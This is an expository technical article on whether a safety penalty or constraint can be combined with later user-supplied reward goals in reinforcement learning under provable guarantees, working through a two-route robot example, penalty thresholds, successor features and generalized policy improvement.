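# Can a safety objective be combined with new user goals under provable guarantees?

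## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns from rewards which actions to take. Its standard theory assumes a single reward that designers specify before training. This assumption fits general-purpose agents badly, because their designers know early on what the agent must avoid, such as colliding with people, but find out what users want from it only once it is in use. The *safety objective* is the part of the aim that designers fix in advance, and a *later goal* is a task reward that a user supplies afterwards. Researchers have proposed several ways of combining the two, and for some of these they have proved theorems about how the agent will behave. The theorems differ considerably in what they cover.

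*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that controls a humanoid robot from ordinary instructions, such as putting a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The system is meant to handle goals it has not encountered before, so engineers cannot test every request in advance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier. Robots running an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, are designed to stop when a person enters their working area, but the company says this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

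In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) model each user's reward as the sum of a part specific to that user and a part shared by all users. The shared part subtracts a large constant for every unsafe action and is otherwise zero. Their slides show three users who want the agent to reach different places but avoid the same danger zone. If the reward for a new goal ignores the zone, an agent that maximises only that reward cuts straight through it. Lin and Brown instead have the agent choose among behaviours it has already learned from the users' preferences. Averaged over six simulated environments, this lowered the safety cost by about 97% compared with pursuing the task reward alone. This large improvement was measured only on the goals they tried, and a guarantee would also have to cover untested goals.

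Lin and Brown's remedy is a case of *composition*, which means building behaviour for a combined objective from values or policies already learned for its parts. Composition is *zero-shot* when the agent acts on a new goal without further training. Theirs is not, because they still train a component on the new task.

### States, policies and values

Theorems of this kind need a model of the agent's world, and nearly all use the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

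In this model, a later goal is a new reward function. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the zero-shot setting as a family of MDPs that share their states, actions and transition probabilities and differ only in the reward. This limits which requests the model covers. A request to fetch a different object may fit, but a request to work on an icy pavement does not, because the same movements have different results there.

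The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

The companion function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The discount factor is a number below 1 that multiplies each further step's reward, which keeps an endless sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 that lies a hundred steps away counts for about 3.7 now. (Tasks that are sure to end can do without discounting, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 1$.)

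Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to find these values. The value of an action is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right]$$

and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ picks in $s$. These are the *Bellman equations*. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out what they achieve: they pin down a sum over an unlimited future with nothing more than one-step rewards and one-step transitions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ are their only solutions, so that anyone who finds a function satisfying the equations has found the value.

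For the best possible policy a maximum over actions takes the place of the average:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\,\right]$$

An agent with $Q^*$, the action values of that best policy, needs no further planning. In each state it takes the *greedy* action, the one with the highest $Q^*$.

### Two routes to one goal

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. It can take a short route of two steps or a long route of six. On the short route, the first step has a 0.1 probability of ending in a hazard, which ends the run. The long route has no risk. Every run ends within six steps, so the example uses no discounting.

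The Bellman equation calculates values backwards from the end. A robot that has survived the first step of the short route loses 1 on the second and gains 10, so its position is worth 9. At the start, the short route is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, while the long route is worth 10 − 6 = 4. A robot that maximizes only the task reward takes the short route and ends in the hazard in one run in ten.

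### Three meanings of "safe"

The simplest way to make the robot care about the hazard is a *penalty*, a negative reward for unsafe outcomes that designers add to the task reward. With a penalty of λ the long route is still worth 4, and the short one is worth

−1 + 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × λ = 7.1 − 0.1λ.

To be safe, in this sense, is to score well on the total. Harm has a price, and enough task reward can pay it.

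For any one policy, the value on the combined reward is its value on the task plus its value on the penalty. But even in this example, adding the best value for each part doesn't give the best combined value. The best the robot can do on the task alone is 7.1, by the short route, and the best it can do on the penalty alone is 0, by the long route. These add up to 7.1, but for any positive λ no route earns that much on the combined reward. An agent that stored the two best values and added them would overestimate what it could earn, because it can't take both routes at once.

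A *safety constraint* takes harm out of the total and sets a separate limit on it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven versions. The most popular gives each step a cost $c$ as well as a reward and asks for

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \xi$$

where $V_r^\pi$ is the expected total reward, $V_c^\pi$ the expected total cost and $\xi$ the limit. If entering the hazard costs 1, the short route has an expected harm of 0.1 and the long route none. A limit of 0.05 rules out always taking the short route. It does not rule out tossing a coin between the two, which has an expected harm of exactly 0.05 and earns 5.55 on average, more than the long route does. Half of all runs then still go past the hazard.

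An average also hides how harm is spread across runs. One harmful event in every tenth run and ten in every hundredth run give the same expected number. Discounting is worse, because it shrinks late harm along with late reward. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Value Functions* that, for a system without randomness, the discounted count of failure is the discount $\gamma$ raised to the power of the time of failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a machine that is certain to fail at step 500 has a discounted harm of about 0.007, which is within a limit of 0.01.

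The strictest meaning of "safe" concerns the probability of any failure. Massiani and colleagues require that the system never enter a set of failure states. Because a state may be harmless in itself but make later failure unavoidable, researchers look for safe sets, from which an agent can avoid failure forever. When outcomes are partly random, it may be impossible to reduce the probability of failure to zero. In one test environment in *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), a random move replaces the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time, so even a careful agent can slip into the lava. The paper therefore calls a policy safe if, from every state, it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Such a policy can still fail often if the environment makes failure hard to avoid.

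Wachi and colleagues link these standards by showing that, in runs of limited length, the chance of at least one unsafe visit is never greater than the expected number of unsafe visits. A limit on expected harm is therefore also a limit on the chance of harm, provided that the harm is not discounted. At a limit of zero, the difference disappears, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they practically never occur. Above zero, the difference matters again. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) limits the cost of every run, which is stricter than setting the same limit on the average. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter standards usually reduce task reward. In the two-route example, the reward falls from 7.1 to 4.

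Researchers disagree about whether safety needs a limit separate from the reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues follow Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward, so designers do better to find the right penalty. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues that a single reward is often not enough, because too small a penalty permits harm and too large a one stops the agent from exploring, and that a constraint is the more natural way to state a safety requirement. For one known task, the choice is largely a matter of convenience, because an engineer can adjust the penalty until the robot behaves safely. But when a user later brings a new goal, the user chooses the scale of its reward, and the engineer is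 no longer there to adjust the penalty. A limit on expected harm means the same thing whatever the size of the task reward, though somebody still has to find a policy that respects it.

### What to ask of a theorem

Because "safe" can mean any of these things, it helps to check what quantity each theorem bounds. Many theorems on composition bound total reward. For instance, *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent choosing among stored policies in each state will earn at least as much on a new task as the best of those policies would, minus a term for errors in the learned values. This bound accounts for harm only if the reward includes a penalty for it.

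Nor does including one turn it into a bound on harm. With the same discounting for both, the value of a policy on the combined reward is

$$V_{r-\lambda c}^\pi = V_r^\pi - \lambda V_c^\pi$$

A lower bound on the left-hand side restricts only the difference on the right, so the two parts can still rise together. If λ is set to 20 in the example, the short route is worth 5.1 and the long route 4. A theorem that the robot will earn a total of at least 4 is then true of both routes, even though the short one ends in the hazard a tenth of the time. A theorem that the robot will earn the highest possible total is worse, because it guarantees that the robot will take the short route.

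A reward bound does limit harm if the maximum task reward is also known. No policy earns more than 7.1 on the task, so a robot with a total reward of at least 4 has an expected harm of at most (7.1 − 4) / 20 = 0.155. But the short route has a harm of 0.1, so this limit rules out nothing. The limit also depends on the user's goal, which determines the maximum task reward.

A theorem's assumptions matter as much as its conclusion. Barreto and colleagues assume that the new task has the same transition probabilities and that every learned value lies within a known distance ε of the true one (the *approximation error*). In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) require zero cost. They prove that, in MDPs with finitely many states and actions, an idealised form of their method achieves this with the highest reward possible for a zero-cost policy. The algorithm they run approximates that ideal,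 and for it they guarantee only local improvements under a condition on the gradients. Assumptions can also concern when the agent must be safe. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that keep an agent safe while it is learning from those that make it safe only once learning has finished. An agent that has to learn each later goal while in use needs the first kind.

Theorems also differ in the range of later goals they cover. A theorem may hold for every reward function, only for weighted sums of features chosen in advance, or only for rewards below a certain size. It may also hold only on average. For example, Di Ventura and colleagues' objective for zero-shot learning is the expected return over a distribution of test rewards. A method can do well on this objective while doing badly on a few of those rewards, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

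A change of scale is about the mildest surprise that a user can spring on a designer. Suppose that the robot's designers settled on a penalty of λ with the original task in mind, and that a user then supplies *goal B*, which multiplies all the task rewards by 10. Reaching the goal is now worth 100 and each step costs 10. The routes, the hazard, its probability and the penalty are as before. The short route is worth

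−10 + 0.9 × (100 − 10) − 0.1 × λ = 71 − 0.1λ,

and the long route is worth 100 − 60 = 40.

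## Adding a fixed penalty for unsafe outcomes

For the first goal, the short route is worth 7.1 − 0.1λ and the long route 4, so the robot takes the long route only if the penalty λ is more than 31. For goal B, the values are 71 − 0.1λ and 40, so the penalty must be more than 310. Suppose the designers set the penalty at 100, more than three times what the first goal required. For the first goal, the short route is then worth −2.9, and the robot takes the long one. For goal B, the short route is worth 61 and the long one 40, so the robot goes past the hazard.

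Each threshold is the riskier route's extra task reward divided by its extra probability of harm. On the first goal, the short route earns 3.1 more than the long one and its probability of harm is 0.1 higher, so the threshold is 3.1 / 0.1 = 31. Rare hazards can therefore require larger penalties than common ones. If the short route ended in the hazard once in a hundred runs instead of once in ten, it would earn 7.91 on the task, and the threshold would rise to 3.91 / 0.01 = 391.

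Multiplying all the task rewards by some number multiplies the threshold by the same number. A user can therefore supply a goal that outweighs any penalty the designers choose, so a fixed penalty can only cover later goals whose rewards are bounded in advance. Designers could impose a bound by rescaling every user's rewards to a fixed range. For example, dividing goal B's rewards by 10 turns it back into the first goal without changing which policy is best at the task. The total reward must also be bounded, because many small rewards can add up over a long run. This requires either limiting the length of runs or discounting.

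A fixed penalty combines the safety objective with the user's goal in the reward, before any learning. The agent still has to find the best policy for the combined reward each time a new goal arrives, so the method is not zero-shot. Most of the theorems describe that best policy, not an agent that is still learning.

### When every action has one certain outcome

The cleanest results assume deterministic dynamics, where each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. Massiani and colleagues divide the states into the largest safe set and the rest, from which failure follows whatever the agent does. They assume that failure comes within some number of steps, $T_f$, once the agent is outside the safe set. An agent that leaves can collect task rewards for a limited time and then pays the penalty, discounted by at most $\gamma^{T_f}$. A large enough penalty therefore makes leaving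 worse than any way of staying. In discrete time their threshold is

$$\lambda^* = \left[\, R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest task reward available outside the safe set, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of the best safe policy across states in the safe set. $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that ends in the safe set, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any other step. For every penalty above $\lambda^*$, all optimal policies avoid failure from every state in the safe set and collect as much task reward as any safe policy can. In theory, raising the penalty further does not reduce the task reward, because a policy that avoids failure never incurs the penalty.

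$\lambda^*$ depends on the user's goal, although the safe set does not. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the reward is 1 for resting at a target position and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty keeps the satellite safe. When the reward is 1 for being near the target position at any speed, the satellite can collect rewards on its way to an unavoidable crash, and the penalty has to be 111. A third reward is reduced for high speed and for thrust, which makes some safe states unattractive, and the penalty has to be 136. The three rewards have similar scales, all between −2 and 1, but a penalty tuned on the first would leave the satellite unsafe under the other two.

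The factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ matters just as much. In another of their examples, a robot loses reward while it stays on a shelf and gains reward while it falls, until it hits the ground and breaks. Their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall lasts as long as the robot's discounting time scale, and about 295 if it lasts five times as long. Designers can lower the threshold by applying the penalty when the robot goes over the edge, if they know where the edge is.

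For later goals a more convenient formula would need only the range of the rewards, and Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, supply one. Their illustration is a car that is still some way from a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. They call such a state irrecoverable, and $H^*$ is the greatest number of steps that can pass before the violation comes. For the car, it is at most the time needed to brake to a standstill. In their model the agent never leaves an unsafe state once it is there, and pays a penalty $K$ on every further step. (The paper's own letter for $K$ is $C$, which is needed below for something else.) With task rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the condition is

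$$K > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The proof compares two extremes. At best, an unsafe action brings $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-K$ forever after. At worst, a safe action brings $r_{\min}$ forever. If $K$ satisfies the condition, the second total is higher than the first, so an optimal agent never takes an unsafe action while a safe one exists. (For this to work, $H^*$ has to count from the unsafe action. Thomas and colleagues define it from the irrecoverable state that the action leads to, which is one step short.)

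For rewards between −1 and 9, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, $K$ must exceed about 2.1. Because the agent incurs this penalty at every step forever, it is equivalent to a single penalty of about 206. With $H^* = 500$, $K$ must exceed about 1,500. The same $K$ works for every reward function within the range, so designers who know $H^*$ and can keep users' rewards within the range could fix $K$ before anyone chooses a goal. Thomas and colleagues' own algorithm instead trains on one task at a time and recomputes $K$ in each round from the rewards observed so far.

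They also prove a version for an agent that has only a learned model of its world. The model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent values each action by the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent chooses safely wherever some action has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Far from familiar states, the sets may have to be so large that no action meets this threshold, and the guarantee then doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't cover the algorithm they tested, which averages over several predictions instead of taking the worst because averaging worked better. On four simulated robots, this algorithm matched or beat the rewards of earlier safe-learning methods with a fraction of the violations.

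### When outcomes are partly random

Randomness makes the problem harder because the agent must compare chances of harm, which can be arbitrarily close together. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which the agent should avoid any action after which the chance of a violation is at least $p$. They assume that after such an action the violation comes within $H$ steps with a probability of at least $q$. The sketch fails because it relies on an inequality in which $K$ is multiplied by $q\gamma^H - p$. They note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so this factor is negative, and no positive penalty satisfies the inequality unless all rewards are negative. A more basic problem is that one action may have a chance of harm just below $p$ and another just above it, and the smaller the difference, the larger the penalty needed to separate them.

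Nangue Tasse and colleagues build this difference into their formula. They look for the *Minmax penalty*, the mildest penalty at unsafe states for which the best policy minimises the probability of ending there, whatever the task rewards. The 2023 version of *ROSARL* gives it as

$$\bar R_{\text{MIN}} = \min\left\{ R_{\text{MIN}},\; (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C} \right\}$$

where $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. The *diameter* $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end. The *controllability* $C$ is the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of ending safely.

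In the two-route example, each step gives a reward of −1 and the last step adds 10, so $R_{\text{MIN}} = -1$ and $R_{\text{MAX}} = 9$. The long route takes six steps, so $D = 6$, and the two routes differ by 0.1 in their chance of ending safely, so $C = 0.1$. The formula gives −10 × 6 / 0.1 = −600. This number replaces the ordinary reward for the step into the hazard, so it should be compared with −32 (the step's −1 minus the threshold of 31). The formula's penalty is therefore about nineteen times larger than the first goal requires. For goal B, the formula gives −6,000.

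According to the 2023 theorem, the best policy is safe for all task rewards if the reward at unsafe states is below $\bar R_{\text{MIN}}$, and unsafe for all task rewards if it is above. The second claim is false. A penalty of 100 corresponds to a reward of −101, far milder than −600, yet the robot still takes the long route on the first goal. A user might also ask for something far from the hazard, in which case the robot needs no penalty.

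Some milder penalties are even safe for every task in the range. The short route is most tempting in the task that gives a reward of 9 for each step of the short route and −1 for each step of the long one. In that task, the short route earns 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 plus a tenth of the hazard's reward, and the long route earns −6. Any hazard reward below −222 therefore keeps the robot on the long route in this task and every other task in the range.

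The 2023 paper defines $C$ as a minimum over all pairs of policies, including pairs that are equally safe. If the example had a second long route, $C$ would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. The obvious fix is to exclude ties and compare only policies that don't randomise, since two policies that choose between the routes with slightly different probabilities can have almost the same risk.

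Even then, the first half also requires the range of rewards to include zero. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 for every step, and a robot can either step straight into a hazard or walk six steps to a safe exit. $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are both −1, so the formula gives −1. But if the hazard's reward is −2, the robot still does better by entering it than by walking to the exit, which gives a total of −6. Widening the range to include 0 changes the formula's result to −6, which is the exact threshold.

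With these repairs, the first half holds as long as the best policy is sure to end its runs. An agent that gives up some safety can gain at most $(R_{\text{MAX}} - R_{\text{MIN}})D$ on the task, and it loses at least $C$ times the size of the penalty. The result is a sufficient penalty for every later goal within a known range. A 2024 poster by Nangue Tasse and colleagues reaches much the same conclusion. It removes the false second half by replacing the exact formula with lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty, both based on $D$ and $C$. It also reports that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the lower bound, which is the harsher of the two.

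### Learning the penalty

Few designers will know $D$ or $C$ for a real environment, so the 2023 algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's learned values. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of this rule, in which the agent tracks its lowest and highest estimated state values and uses the difference as the penalty. The rule works with any learning algorithm and, unlike a fixed penalty, adjusts automatically to the scale of a new goal.

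However, the rule fails in the two-route example. If the robot has exact values for the first goal, the highest is 9, one step before the end, and the lowest is 5, one step into the long route, so the difference is 4. Counting a finished run as worth 0 raises the difference to 9, but the short route is still worth 6.2 and the long route only 4. Wrong estimates early in training may widen the range, but they are not guaranteed to widen it to 31. The rule has no counterpart to the division by $C$, except where some states are dangerous whatever the agent does. There, a larger penalty reduces the lowest value, which raises the penalty again.

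The experiments are more encouraging. In the 2023 paper, an agent in a small grid with lava needed only a small penalty when its moves always succeeded, and learned larger ones as random slips became more frequent. A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The standard version lets a run continue after an unsafe event, so the researchers changed it to end the run there, according to *geraudnt/rosarl*, the paper's code repository. In one navigation task, they compared TRPO, an ordinary policy-learning algorithm, with and without the learned penalty, and also tested two methods that limit expected cost, both with the limit set to zero. Ordinary TRPO and the two cost-limiting methods earned high rewards on short, risky paths and collided often. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less and still learned to reach the goal, though it earned less reward along the way.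 The 2026 paper also reports safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks.

These are good results for a rule that needs no tuning, but the researchers tested each agent on the same task it had trained on. The method also treats all harm as equally bad and assumes that any harm ends the run. A robot that breaks a vase receives the same penalty as one that hits a child, and the theory doesn't cover robots that can do damage and keep going.

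### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

The theorems let designers choose a penalty so large that no user could outweigh it, because larger penalties preserve both safety and optimality for an agent that already has the right values. An agent that is still learning has to estimate those values from experience, and large penalties make the estimates noisy. On the first goal, a run along the short route returns 8 with probability 0.9 and −1 − λ otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.3 × (9 + λ). With a penalty of 31, the standard deviation is 12, and the robot needs roughly 144 runs to estimate the average to within 1. With a penalty of 600, it needs more than 33,000 runs.

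The agent needs such precision when it must choose between equally risky actions whose task rewards differ by a point or two, but not to see that the short route is bad. Large penalties also discourage exploration. When Thomas and colleagues fixed $K$ at several values, the larger ones led to fewer violations but slower growth in reward. So a designer who sets the penalty high enough for the most extreme goal a user might bring makes all the ordinary goals slower to learn.

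### Agents that keep some randomness

Many current algorithms reward the agent for acting partly at random, which helps it to explore. In this method, called *entropy regularisation*, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus, which is the entropy of its policy multiplied by a number α called the *temperature*. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy under this objective gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty can then reproduce the safe policy exactly.

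They instead prove an approximate guarantee for deterministic dynamics with finitely many states and actions. For any temperature and any small positive δ, every penalty above some threshold keeps the probability of each action that leaves the safe set at or below δ. A large enough penalty also brings the policy as close as desired to the best entropy-regularised policy among the safe ones. If δ is small enough, an agent that always takes its most probable action is completely safe. This is useful because engineers often deploy agents that way.

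If an agent keeps acting at random, δ is a limit for each step, not for the whole run. An agent with a 0.001 probability of taking a fatal action at each step has a 63% chance of taking one within a thousand steps. The penalty also has to grow with the temperature α, even if the goal stays the same. In the two-route example with a penalty of 100, a robot with α = 1 takes the short route about once in a thousand runs, while a robot with α = 10 takes it in about one run out of three.

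In return, the randomness teaches the agent to keep its distance from hazards, because states close to a hazard leave fewer safe actions and so offer less entropy. Massiani and colleagues trained agents without disturbances, then tested them under added noise, with each agent taking its most probable actions. A pendulum whose reward drew it towards a dangerous angle settled closer to upright at higher temperatures and withstood stronger noise. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and at high temperatures training sometimes produced a robot that stood still. They showed this robustness only in experiments and leave its proof to future work.

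## Reusing learned policies: successor features and generalized policy improvement

With a fixed penalty, the agent has to learn a new policy whenever a user brings a new goal. Barreto and colleagues proposed a method that avoids this training by having the agent learn a library of policies beforehand. When a goal arrives, the agent calculates what each stored policy would earn on it and combines the policies by a simple rule. Two theorems describe how much the combined policy earns.

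### Separating the goal from the world

The method assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of *features*. A feature is a number that describes a step, such as 1 if the robot reaches the goal in that step and 0 if it doesn't. If φ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights, then

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

where the dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. The features stay the same from task to task, so a new goal is simply a new $w$. The weights don't change during a run either, which means that they can move outside the expected sum that defines $Q$:

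$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_0 \cdot w + \gamma\,\phi_1 \cdot w + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_0 + \gamma\,\phi_1 + \dots\right] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The entries of ψ are the *successor features*. Each is the expected discounted total of one feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows π afterwards. They depend on the policy and on the world's transition probabilities, but not on the goal. They satisfy a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so an algorithm that learns values can also learn successor features. Once the agent has ψ for a stored policy, it can compute that policy's value on any new goal with one multiplication per feature. If the user doesn't state the weights, the agent first has to estimate them from examples of rewards, which is an ordinary regression problem.

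Three features are enough for the two-route example. The first counts steps, the second marks arrival at the goal and the third marks the hazard. A robot on the short route always takes the first step and takes the second with probability 0.9, so it averages 1.9 steps. It reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and ends in the hazard with probability 0.1. Without discounting, ψ is (1.9, 0.9, 0.1) for the short route and (6, 1, 0) for the long one.

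### Two theorems about reward

The rule for combining stored policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ is *generalized policy improvement* (GPI):

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

In each state, the agent evaluates every available action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. It may therefore act like one stored policy for a while and then like another.

If every learned value is within ε of the true one, Barreto and colleagues prove that

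$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

for all states and actions. Apart from the error term, the agent earns at least as much as the best stored policy would. It may earn more if different policies are best in different states.

The proof is simplest with exact values. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the highest value of action $a$ in state $s$ under any stored policy. Suppose the agent takes $a$, chooses its next action by GPI and then receives the $Q_{\max}$ value of that action. GPI picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, so the total is at least what any stored policy would get after taking $a$, and therefore at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$. Repeating the argument extends this bound to any number of GPI choices. In the limit, the agent makes every choice by GPI and receives $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is therefore also at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$.

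With errors in its estimates, the agent can lose up to 2ε on a single choice, because it may overrate a poor action by ε and underrate a good one by ε. With discounting, the total loss over an endless run is at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε for γ = 0.99. The theorem requires a γ below 1, but the same argument works without discounting if runs have a limited length. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, prove a version in which the agent loses at most 2ε for each remaining step, which is at most 12ε in the two-route example.

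The other theorem compares GPI with the best possible policy for the new goal. Suppose each stored policy is optimal for some earlier task with weights $w_j$, and let $\phi_{\max}$ be the greatest length of the feature vector for any step. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \varepsilon\right)$$

An agent that has learned the best policy for a similar goal will lose little by reusing it on the new one. If the rewards of two tasks never differ by more than δ in a single step, a policy's value differs by at most δ/(1−γ) between them. The best policy for one task therefore loses at most 2δ/(1−γ) on the other, compared with that task's own best policy.

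This bound is often too loose to be useful. Between the first goal and goal B, the reward for the last step of a route rises by 81, from 9 to 90. Without discounting, the bound therefore guarantees only that a library learned for the first goal loses at most 2 × 6 × 81 = 972 on goal B, where no policy can earn more than 71.

In practice the method does far better than that. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated four-room building, where the agent collected three kinds of object over 250 tasks. The agent earned more than twice as much reward as it did with an earlier method for reusing policies. But a safety objective needs at least one weight that stays negative whatever the user wants, and this experiment had none. Each task drew new rewards for all three kinds of object at random, so an object to avoid in one task could be worth collecting in the next.

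In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) extend the second theorem to any reward function, including those that are not weighted sums of the chosen features. Their bound adds a term for the largest one-step gap between the true reward and a weighted sum that approximates it. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 1 in a single state is enough for the bound to allow a loss of 200. They also show that the reward functions of known tasks can serve as features. Designers can therefore make the safety objective a feature, and the matching entry of ψ is then an ordinary value function for harm.

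### Harm as one of the features

The first goal has weights of −1 for each step and 10 for the goal, and goal B has weights of −10 and 100. Multiplying them by ψ gives the value of each route:

| Route | ψ (steps, goal, hazard) | First goal, hazard weight −100 | Goal B, hazard weight −100 | Goal B, hazard weight −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (1.9, 0.9, 0.1) | −2.9 | 61 | −29 |
| Long | (6, 1, 0) | 4 | 40 | 40 |

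With a hazard weight of −100, GPI sends the robot along the long route for the first goal and along the short route for goal B. With goal B, the robot ends in the hazard in one run out of ten. All the learned values are correct, and the GPI theorem holds, since the robot earns 61, as much as the best stored policy. The theorem sets a lower bound on the weighted sum ψ·w but does not limit the hazard entry of ψ.

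This is the same weakness the fixed penalty had, but it is easier to miss here. The designers may have tested every policy in the library, and the robot needs no new training that might alert anyone to a change in its behaviour. The problem could be detected from ψ, which contains the expected harm of each route as a separate entry, but GPI adds that entry to the rest and compares only the totals.

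### Is a library of safe policies enough?

GPI as defined above can produce an unsafe policy even when every stored policy is safe. Suppose that the robot has stored only the policy that takes the long route, which has no risk. GPI compares all actions available at the start, including the first step of the short route, which the stored policy would never take. If the robot survives that step, it can only walk on to the goal, and the stored policy does so. The step is therefore worth 61 for goal B, against 40 for the long route, so the robot takes it. The resulting policy has a risk of 0.1.

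A stricter rule avoids this by letting the agent take only actions that some stored policy would take in its current state. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, study such a rule for teams of agents, in which the whole team copies whichever stored policy has the highest value in the current state. They prove that if the values are exact, the team never earns less reward than any stored policy would. They call this property "safety", but it concerns only reward and does not limit harm.

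The stricter rule guarantees that the agent avoids harm if every stored policy is certain to avoid failure from every state in $S$, the largest safe set. When the agent is in $S$ and takes the action of one stored policy, that policy can still avoid failure from the next state, so the next state is also in $S$. Every other stored policy is safe there too, so the agent may switch to any of them. By induction, it never leaves $S$, however often it switches.

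This argument does not depend on the values. The agent stays safe for every later goal, at any scale of reward and with any error in ψ, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. A poor estimate can only make it choose the wrong safe policy. Designers can use the results on penalties to obtain a suitable library. In a deterministic world, Massiani and colleagues' threshold ensures that an optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the safe set. This approach makes the agent less flexible, because in each state it can take only the actions that some stored policy would take there.

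The condition covers all of $S$ because a policy that is safe on its own usual path may fail when a switch starts it in an unfamiliar state. For example, a robot might follow one policy into a narrow corridor and then switch to another that has never learned to walk in one.

The guarantee also does not extend to policies that are only nearly safe. Suppose a robot can move between two platforms joined by a bridge, and each crossing has a 0.05 probability of a fall that ends the run. One stored policy crosses from west to east and the other from east to west, and each stops after crossing. From either platform, each policy has a risk of at most 0.05. A user then sets a reward of 6 for each attempt to cross and −100 for a fall, so an attempt is worth 6 − 5 = 1 on average, while stopping is worth 0. GPI therefore keeps sending the robot back and forth, using one policy to go east and the other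 to return west. The probability of a fall within twenty attempts is 64%. The stricter rule does not prevent this, because every crossing is an action of a stored policy.

### Scaling the harm weight to the goal

Another remedy is for the designers to set the hazard weight after they know the new goal. Goal B multiplies the first goal's task rewards by 10, so they can multiply the hazard weight by 10 too, to −1,000. The robot then takes the long route, as the last column of the table shows.

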